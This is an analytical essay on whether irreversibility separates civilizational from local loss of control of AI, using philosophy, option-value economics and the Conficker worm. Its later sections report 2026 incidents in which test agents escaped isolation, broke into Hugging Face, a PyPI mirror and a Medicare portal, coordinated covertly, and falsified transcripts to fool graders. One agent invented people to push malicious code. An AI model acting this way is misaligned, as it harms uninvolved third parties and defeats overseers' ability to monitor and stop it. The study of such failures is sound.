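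Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to deal with. For instance, people who no longer trust any source of information will find it hard to agree on what to do about unemployment.

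Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative route as a zigzag because society partly recovers from many of the disruptions along the way. A government that looked only at how each incident ended might be reassured that engineers had stopped the attacks and restored the power every time, and might not notice that each recovery took longer than the one before. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish failures that die away from failures that grow, and they consider this distinction more useful than asking whether a system ever fails.

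### Could people still turn back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh on the grounds that people would notice what was happening and stop it. He argues that the scenarios contain much feedback that makes matters worse but none that restrains the process. Societies have rarely accepted disruptive technology so passively. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have struck over AI and demanded rules to protect their members. Jedlička thinks such resistance may grow, partly because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise.

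Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour markets and political systems, so they are likely to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. These differences could help recovery, because a society that has lost a skill can relearn it from one that has kept it. Jedlička adds that people could resist advanced AI before it arrives. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to its expected arrival become strong enough to redirect its development.

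Humanity has reversed course before. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists found that certain industrial chemicals were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually begun to recover. But giving up one family of chemicals was much easier than removing AI from every part of the economy would be.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that noticing the problem may not be enough. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. A state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict protests and break them up before they had any effect. Their argument also casts doubt on the historical examples. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers refuse to fire. Gradual disempowerment would remove both sources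 of leverage, so these kinds of resistance may no longer work.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed uprising can fix a society's course permanently, that past escapes do not guarantee another one, and even that humanity could lose control for good. He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict and largely assume that AI would help governments contain it. He also makes a good case that people will resist while they still have leverage, which would make the decline less smooth and uniform than the gradual scenarios suggest. But he does not show that resistance could still succeed once that leverage is gone. If both sides are right about their stronger points, gradual loss of control is reversible for a long time and then becomes steadily less so.

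### A line that presupposes an event

Asking whether people can regain control assumes that they lost it at some point, from which one can measure how long recovery takes. There was no such point for the company that stopped hiring dispatchers. One could choose the eighth year, when it first had too few of them, but if its neighbours could lend it staff, the date would be later.

Applying the test to each step separately is misleading. When the company bought the AI system, it could have switched back the next day. In each of the following years, it could have hired twenty new dispatchers. Judged at the time, each decision counts as recoverable and therefore local. An inspector who used the test this way could record a long series of local losses, or no losses, while a civilizational loss took place.

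The event that triggers collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative route is hard to classify usefully, because it may be a modest shock that a sturdier society would have absorbed. The same shock could be local in one decade and civilizational in the next. Calling it a civilizational loss of control would encourage governments to concentrate on preventing shocks, even though the preceding years of decline made the collapse irreversible.

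The line can cover gradual losses if the test is applied to the condition of a society at a given date, and again a few years later. Each time, one would ask who could still restore the range of goals that people used to be able to reach, how much it would cost and how long it would take. This is better than limiting the line to sudden losses, which would be simpler but would exclude one of the main ways in which humanity might lose its future. For the electricity company, the time needed to return to human operation grows from one night to several years. Its managers could find this out by having staff run the grid by hand for a day.

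Kulveit and colleagues suggest several economy-wide metrics, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. These would measure how far people had withdrawn from running things, but not directly whether they could return, which also depends on the skills they have kept and on whether enough of them would act together.

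Testing a society's condition this way creates a problem for emergency planners, who need a threshold for acting. Recovery time lengthens gradually, so somebody would have to decide in advance how long is too long.

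## Should irreversibility count for more than the size of the harm?

How long a recovery is too long depends on why permanence matters. Suppose an AI system disrupts food supplies around the world, and 30 million people die in the year it takes engineers to shut it down. Now suppose copies of a modest AI model settle on a few thousand old computers and slow them slightly, and nobody ever manages to remove them all. Only the loss of control over the copies is irreversible, but almost everyone would think the famine worse. Those who give special weight to permanence draw on philosophy and environmental economics, and neither field treats permanence as a substitute for the size of the harm.

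### What a permanent loss takes away

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. He called a risk "endurable" if people can recover from it or cope with the damage, and "terminal" if it would annihilate or irreversibly cripple them. By this standard, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years are both endurable for humanity, though Bostrom stresses that endurable does not mean acceptable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

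*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) likewise defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. That could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, or a dystopia that nobody can escape. An irreversible loss of control most resembles the dystopia.

The usual argument for giving permanence so much weight comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) quotes at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. Bostrom calculates that if the planet supported a billion people for that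 long, at least 10^16 people could still live. That is more than a million times the number alive today, whereas the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population.

In this argument, a permanent loss is worse because it is larger once future people are included. Some philosophers reject that step. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that extinction is less clearly an enormous harm on a "person-affecting" view, which holds roughly that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. But she expects that even people who doubt the badness of extinction would count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe of the same order. An irreversible loss of control could also have living victims in every generation, so the case for taking permanence seriously is easier to make for it than for extinction.

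Bostrom offers another argument that doesn't depend on counting future lives. People may be badly wrong about what is worth wanting, so they should preserve their ability to find out and change course. He imagines a reliable genie that grants humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal at the time but turned out to be dismal. AI systems that governed the world well by today's standards but that nobody could ever redirect would create the same danger. If people had permanently fixed their standards in 1800, slavery would still be legal in much of the world. Permanent rule by such AI systems still might not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which requires a drastic loss as well as a permanent one.

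### What an open choice is worth

Environmental economists reached a related conclusion about decisions with much shorter time horizons. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should let loggers clear an ancient redwood forest if it does not yet know how much people will value the forest later. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both analyses found that when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value.

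Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a two-period model. The same model fits a government deciding whether to let an AI system run the country's hospitals. Deployment brings a benefit of €10 billion in each period, but with a probability of 0.2 the system has a hidden flaw that turns the second period's benefit into a loss of €60 billion. The government will know by the start of the second period whether the flaw exists, even if it has not yet deployed the system. If it has deployed the system, it can withdraw it then only if the hospitals have kept enough doctors in practice.

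| Choice in the first period | No flaw (probability 0.8) | Flaw (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, with withdrawal possible | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 18 |
| Deploy, with withdrawal impossible | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait, then deploy if there is no flaw | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 8 |

If the government can withdraw the system, the average outcome is 18 for deploying at once and 8 for waiting, so it should deploy. If it cannot, the average for deploying falls to 6, so it should wait. The benefits, the flaw and its probability are the same in both cases, so irreversibility alone changes the right decision. This result does not assume that the government is risk-averse, because the calculation only averages the outcomes.

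A government that waits will learn about the flaw before it has to choose, but an analyst could easily miss this by averaging too early. In the second period, a deployed system yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 on average. The analyst might conclude that a government that waits will never deploy, so waiting is worth nothing and deploying now for 6 is better. Fisher defines the option value as the value of waiting with knowledge of the flaw minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 8 − 0 = 8. Henry proved that replacing uncertain quantities with their averages leads people to make irreversible decisions too often.

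The option has value only if waiting brings knowledge. If the government could discover the flaw only by deploying the system, waiting would be worth nothing, and the government would do better to deploy for 6 even if it could not reverse the decision. This is a serious problem for AI because some faults may appear only in widespread use. A trial in one region could help if officials could end it and the flaw would show up at that scale. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

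The size of the harm still matters in this model. If the harm from the flaw were 40 instead of 60, deploying without a way back would be worth 10 + 8 − 8 = 10, which is more than waiting is worth. With these probabilities, irreversibility changes the decision only when the harm exceeds 50.

The right decision also doesn't change at the point where withdrawal becomes impossible. Suppose the government can withdraw the system, but at a cost. If withdrawal costs 30, deploying at once is worth 18 − 0.2 × 30 = 12. If it costs 50, deploying is worth 8, the same as waiting, and at any higher cost the government should wait. The government should therefore wait whether withdrawal costs 55 or is impossible. Gruetzemacher's distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery matters a great deal for planning a response, but it may make no difference to whether a government should take the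 risk.

Permanence matters more as the future gets longer. With ten later periods instead of one, and no discount for distant years, deploying without the ability to withdraw is worth −30, waiting is worth 80, and deploying with the ability to withdraw is worth 90. That ability is therefore worth 120 rather than 12. Parfit's argument is an extreme case, with a future of a billion years.

### Mistakes that people can learn from

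People have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error. Bostrom lists car accidents, epidemics, Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical disaster among the hazards that shaped human habits and institutions. After each one, the survivors could limit the damage, work out what had gone wrong and change the rules. After a permanent loss of control, people might understand their mistake but have no power to correct it. Irreversibility matters here in a way that the number of deaths does not, because even a terrible disaster can make the next one less likely if people can still change how they live.

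People can sometimes learn about large failures from small ones. Bostrom mentions that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the risk from a species-destroying one, though he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. AI falls in between, because engineers can study an agent that evaded its restrictions for an afternoon, but since they could switch it off, they learn less about what would happen if nobody could.

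Acting before a disaster has dangers of its own, and a government that tried to prevent one irreversible loss by any means could cause another. Bostrom warns that officials could exploit speculative fears to expand oppressive security agencies. He adds that worldwide surveillance strict enough to suppress every dangerous technology might help a repressive regime stay in power for good.

### Irreversible in what respect?

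The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that irreversibility means much until someone specifies what has been lost. Every act is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs in one direction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives as one example an afternoon of tennis, which uses up hours that nobody can spend working instead. The hospital example involves a more serious loss of this kind. A government that waits loses the first period's benefit of 10 permanently, and if part of that benefit is better treatment, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived.

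Sunstein treats irreversibility as a matter of degree and suggests asking how much money and time it would take to reverse a change. People can replant some forests, for example. He also argues that the harm must be serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but that does not justify a special policy to prevent such losses. Similarly, American courts require a harm to be both irreparable and serious before they issue a preliminary injunction, which halts an activity until the case is decided. On this view, irreversibility adds weight to a harm in proportion to its size, so a permanent but trivial harm still counts for little.

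Sunstein also describes a kind of irreversible loss that money cannot measure. People who mourn an extinct species mean that something unique is gone and that a payment of equal value would not replace it. Humanity's control over its future might be unique in this way. If AI systems made everyone rich but left them unable to change anything important, the wealth would not replace the control they had lost. Sunstein cautions that recognising such a loss does not settle what to do about it.

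Even when a harm would be both large and irreversible, preventing it may cause other irreversible losses. Sunstein gives the example of climate policy. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks, and money spent on new equipment cannot be recovered. He still concludes that the losses from climate change justify spending more to cut emissions, but he bases this on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, which cannot be inferred from their irreversibility.

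### The worm that outlived its makers

The Conficker worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, is a good test of how much permanence matters when the harm is not severe. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed only weeks earlier. By January 2009, about a third of machines still lacked the fix. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. Defenders had to block all 250, because the worm's creators needed to register only one to take command.

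The Conficker Working Group, an informal coalition of companies, researchers and internet registries, largely managed to do so. The worm's authors responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, members said their greatest success was keeping the worm's authors from controlling the infected machines, and their greatest failure was being unable to clean them. Some doubted that a complete clean-up had ever been realistic.

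*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) examined the Conficker worm six years after it appeared. The worm's creators had long since abandoned it, but nearly a million machines were still infected. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, with no visible effect. CyberScoop (2017) reported more than 2.5 million infections that year.

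The known harm was modest by comparison. Small errors by the defenders in March 2009 let the worm's creators update some of the machines, and in April those machines began showing ads for fake antivirus software priced at $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought it, and police later arrested several members of the $72 million fraud ring behind it. CyberScoop notes that the worm itself does not destroy or steal data. The attacks on critical internet infrastructure that experts had feared never came.

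Anyone can remove the Conficker worm from a particular computer, so the infection is not strictly irreversible. But nobody found a way to get every owner to do it, and society kept functioning anyway. This supports the view that people could live with some AI systems they can never fully remove.

The comparison should not be too reassuring. Containment worked partly because the worm could not improve without its creators, who increased the number of addresses from 250 to 50,000 within months while they were active. An AI system that could rewrite its own code would be more like a Conficker whose creators kept updating it. Asghari and colleagues also note that the infected machines remain open to other attackers, so a permanent infection that does little harm now may do more later.

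### Adding scope

One reply to the Conficker case is that an irreversible loss is civilizational only if it is also worldwide. Bostrom's grid combines these two conditions. The table below adapts his grid, and each cell gives one example of loss of control of AI and one example from another field.

| | Recoverable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Local | A factory fire; an agent that disables a company's network until staff shut it off | The destruction of a people by genocide; copies of a weak model that nobody can remove from a few thousand computers |
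| Worldwide | A world war; twenty years in which nobody can redirect the AI systems that run every country, after which people regain control | Human extinction; AI systems that run every country and that nobody can ever redirect |

Irreversibility is not sufficient for a civilizational loss, because both examples in the top right cell are permanent but leave the rest of humanity able to shape its future. The examples also differ enormously in severity. Bostrom uses genocide as an example of a risk that is terminal for its victims but not for the species. A classification that only grouped genocide with a few infected computers would be useless for deciding how urgently to respond, so the two conditions together cannot replace a measure of harm.

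"Worldwide" has to describe how much control people lose, not how far the AI system spreads. Otherwise Conficker, which infected computers in almost every country, would belong in the bottom row.

It is harder to settle whether irreversibility is necessary, and the answer depends on the bottom left cell, which covers vast but temporary losses. A world war can kill tens of millions of people and leave civilization able to rebuild. Likewise, people who regain control after twenty years under AI systems have suffered a terrible loss but still have their long-term future. If "civilizational" refers to that future, irreversibility is necessary, and the twenty years do not qualify. But they are not local either, since no unaffected part of the world could respond. Adding scope therefore solves the problem of permanent but minor losses, but not the problem of vast but temporary ones. Irreversibility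 is a good way to distinguish among worldwide losses, but it does not separate them from local ones.

A worldwide loss of control that people eventually recover from still deserves extraordinary precautions. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms. When a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected harm from such disasters. The second principle would apply to the twenty-year case even if everyone knew that the loss of control would end.

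Anyone who classifies a worldwide loss as irreversible must also explain why people would not recover. Bostrom asks for such an explanation in scenarios where civilization collapses for good, since one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, even after a nuclear war. He suggests a few possible reasons they would not, such as the permanent destruction of a resource they would need. Loss of control differs from most disasters because an AI system that works against human control might resist every attempt to regain it. In cases without such an opponent, such as gradual disempowerment, the explanation has to be that people have lost the skills and leverage they would need to recover, which is easier to dispute.

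Greaves offers a way to avoid treating permanence as all or nothing. She suggests defining an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and considers both 50% and 90% reasonable thresholds. Suppose AI systems take over the world, with a 60% chance that people never regain control and lose almost everything of value, and a 40% chance that they recover quickly and lose little. The expected loss is about 60%, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. If earlier preparations had raised the chance of recovery to 60%, the expected loss would be about 40%, and the same takeover would not count at either threshold.

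## On which side of the line do the incidents of 2026 fall?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were training or testing broke into the systems of unrelated organisations or tried to deceive people who weren't involved in the work. None of these losses of control was permanent, so they would all count as local under the proposed line. But they ended in very different ways, and several ended before anyone noticed them.

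### An attack that its victim stopped

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws. It had tried to seal the agents off from the internet and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the agents that later caused trouble used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

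The agents reached the internet on 8 July. According to OpenAI, they inferred that solutions to their tasks might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and they were inside its production systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Some accounts give the incident's length as four and a half days and others as two and a half. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the longer figure covers the whole campaign from 9 July. The shorter one covers only the time inside Hugging Face.

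OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its automated monitoring. Its staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows that they did this without knowing whose AI they were dealing with. They also needed an AI model to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on the commercial models they tried first could not distinguish defenders from attackers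 and blocked the work, so they used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

OpenAI took another week to find out that the agents were its own. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later its monitoring raised a seemingly unrelated alert about agents inside its own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. By then it was 20 July, nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, as The Decoder reports.

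In its public statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity. Chance may also have helped. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, when two batches of test runs ended, and METR does not know why. The defenders therefore faced fewer agents on the last day than at the peak.

### Control regained, then lost again

OpenAI could have acted sooner. In May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents knocked out an internal server with the traffic they generated. The next day, investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server, so they took it offline, cancelled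 the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July the agents were on the internet again, and the next day they found a new flaw that gave them wider access.

On 5 July OpenAI had regained control by any ordinary standard, but the recovery lasted about three days. A similar relapse caused the alert of 19 July. Agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's servers. These agents needed only the leftover keys, whereas the AI system that Gruetzemacher imagined had to reassemble itself from hidden pieces before it could return.

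A yes-or-no test of recoverability misses these relapses, because it records only that OpenAI regained control in the end. It also doesn't measure damage. Hugging Face could replace every credential, and it found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. But the agents had copied private data and put some of it where the public could reach it. Nobody can make that data secret again, so this recoverable loss of control did irreversible damage.

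The records of the attack are also imperfect. METR estimates that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, mostly to test whether they could deceive an automated grader. It found no case in which agents later erased evidence of what they had done, but it could not rule this out.

### Runs that nobody stopped

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In its search for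 a hidden piece of text, Claude entered real companies' systems.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic gives a different ending for each of the four:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive of four runs it downloaded users' data and deleted a user account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded.
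- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter the firm's database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.
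- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application and stopped by itself, after concluding that its target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** had accidentally made its own exercise impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. It then entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. It went on until it had used up the amount of text that the test allowed it to process.

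Anthropic's staff did not end any of these runs, though they could have done so at any moment if they had been watching. It is therefore odd to ask how they regained control. In terms of Chin and colleagues' control loop, Anthropic could still intervene, but for up to seven months it did not sense any reason to. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

The research model's decision to stop looks like the best of the four endings, but it may have been luck. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised the company's name, allowing up to ten more actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have reached even odds of stopping after about 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are closely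 linked, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

The breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also ended without anyone noticing, and the victim took even longer to find out. On 18 June an OpenAI model that was researching the cost of Australian health care got into parts of a statistics service that the government says were not public. OpenAI found this in mid-August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Staff read the email the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

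The 84 days between the breach and the email consist of two delays. Nobody knew about the breach for about eight weeks, and for almost four more weeks OpenAI knew but the Australian government did not. OpenAI says it wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and it accepts that it should have shared its early findings. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, and a reporting rule could have removed most of the second.

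The delay also made it harder to establish what had happened. OpenAI says its model read aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the model also wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still checking in late September. Both sides say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records. If Albanese is right, Services Australia had the files on its server for almost three months without knowing it had to remove them.

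### An hour to stop, three days to notice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. In July it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it.

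On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. No other organisation in these cases caught its own agents while they were still acting against outsiders.

But the agents had been active for three days by then, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time. Outsiders had prevented the harm. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it, and a member of the public who suspected a trap opened the code only in a secure environment. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. GitHub, which hosts the project, later helped remove what the agents had left, including instructions that one agent had written for others and that later agents had found and used.

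AISI has found no real-world harm, but it admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The agents' first unsanctioned actions came four days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face incident.

### Loss of control or poor containment?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly called the Hugging Face case a real loss of control. The computer scientist Cal Newport and others saw it instead as a case of people containing the AI poorly.

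Much of the evidence fits Newport's view. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of its agents impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. When OpenAI later gave its models the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic left an internet connection open and never told Claude which systems were off limits. AISI deliberately opened an internet connection and did not forbid its agents to deceive people.

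Anthropic took a similar view at first. In July it described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software through which a model acts. Anthropic changed its view in September, after replaying the transcripts with small changes to see what made the models stop.

The results for Mythos 5 were the most worrying. At one point in the transcript, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only a flat statement that it was dealing with a live public system stopped it from uploading the package at that point. Anthropic also inserted a reminder that the model must not touch anything outside the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder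 was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more steps, so the reminder did not give people reliable control.

Opus 4.7 was easier to direct. In the unaltered replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut this to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Newport's is the better description of this model, because it would have obeyed a limit if someone had set one.

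METR reports that the Hugging Face agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each target, and that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. They also put a lot of effort into ways to falsify their own records. Of all the cases, Altman's label fits this one best.

The two descriptions are compatible, because poor containment can cause a loss of control. A driver who skids on bald tyres has lost control of the car, even though a mechanic could have prevented it. Newport's description is useful for deciding what to repair, but less useful for deciding whether people could direct or stop the agents at the time. At Hugging Face, for several days, the only people trying to stop the agents did not know whose they were.

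Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends more on the choice of definition than on the choice of cause. All of them qualify under the literal reading of the EU's Code of Practice, where losing any one of the three abilities is enough. None qualifies under the wording that Bengio and colleagues adopted in February 2026, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI had to rebuild several systems and withdraw a family of models, which was expensive but well within its means.

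### One label for every case

All these incidents fall on the local side of the line, because society could still respond, and did. But the same label covers an attack by 700 agents on a major company, a single agent that read one person's details, and a rejected piece of code. It also covers the Replit coding agent that wiped a production database in 2025. The label would not help an official decide which case to investigate first.

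Delay in detection and dependence on outsiders seem to better indicate how close each incident came to something worse. In the table, "operator" means the organisation running the agents.

| Incident | Began | Operator recognised it | Delay | Outsiders who limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test runs | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | A project maintainer and a cautious member of the public |
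| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | About 8 weeks | None known |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | Up to nearly 4 months | PyPI, in one of the three |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | None known |

Ranking the incidents by delay alone puts the Opus 4.6 incident at the top and the Hugging Face attack near the bottom, although the Hugging Face attack was far larger. A delay is dangerous mainly while the agents are still active or could return. Each of Anthropic's runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the Opus 4.6 agent was inactive for nearly all of the seven months. The victim remained exposed to anyone else who found the same weakness, but the agent had no further chance to use it.

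Comparing the delay with the agents' speed is more informative. At Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. OpenAI took nine days to recognise what was happening, more than sixteen times as long. Hugging Face took about two and a half days to shut the agents out, more than four times as long. By this measure, the Hugging Face attack was the most dangerous of the incidents with known timings, because the agents could have done much more in the time they had.

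The long delays are stronger evidence about the operators than about the incidents. If Anthropic could overlook a minor intrusion for seven months, it might have overlooked a serious one that began in the same way. That is a reason to worry about its monitoring in the first half of 2026, regardless of what the Opus 4.6 agent did.

Dependence on outsiders is harder to interpret. A loss is recoverable if anyone can restore control, so relying on outsiders is not in itself a fault, and a society with many alert maintainers is safer than one without them. The important question is what would have happened if they had failed. Without Hugging Face's defenders, the next safeguard would have been OpenAI's alert six days later, on 19 July, which concerned other activity. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, AISI could still have ended its test runs within the hour, but it could not have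 recalled the code from everyone who had installed it. The AISI incident did no known harm, but it came closer to spreading beyond its operator's reach than the lack of damage suggests.

Both measures show how close an incident came to being larger. They are much less useful for judging how close it came to being irreversible, because in every case people could switch the models off once they knew what was happening. Switching models off depends on knowing where they are running. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still in use.

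## Would breadth, number of systems or duration divide better?

All the incidents of 2026 fall on the local side of the proposed line, so an official who wants to rank them needs another criterion. The official could grade each loss of control by how much damage it does, how many countries it reaches, how many AI systems take part or how long it lasts. Some researchers prefer to look for warning signs before there is any outcome to grade.

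### Three degrees of loss

The most detailed alternative is the taxonomy that Stix and colleagues published in November 2025. It has three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain. The Replit agent's deletion of a database belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
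- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues based these degrees on a review of 130 works. They found 40 passages that explained in some detail how AI could bring about a particular outcome and that fitted at least one of four leading definitions of loss of control. Of the 12 scenarios whose cost they could estimate, four end in human extinction. The others include two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war.

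The researchers place each scenario on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and stopping the harmful process it has already begun. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes. Persistence does not include repairing the damage, which would be like standing the fallen dominoes back up.

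Both axes run from 0 to 100, and an event's score depends on its cost in dollars:

score = 100 × log10(cost) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

An event that cost $550 trillion, slightly more than the estimate used for human extinction, would score 100, and an event that cost one dollar would score 0. Every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The border between Deviation and Bounded loss of control lies at $1.4 billion, which scores 100 × 9.146 / 14.740 = 62, where 9.146 and 14.740 are the base-10 logarithms of 1.4 billion and 550 trillion.

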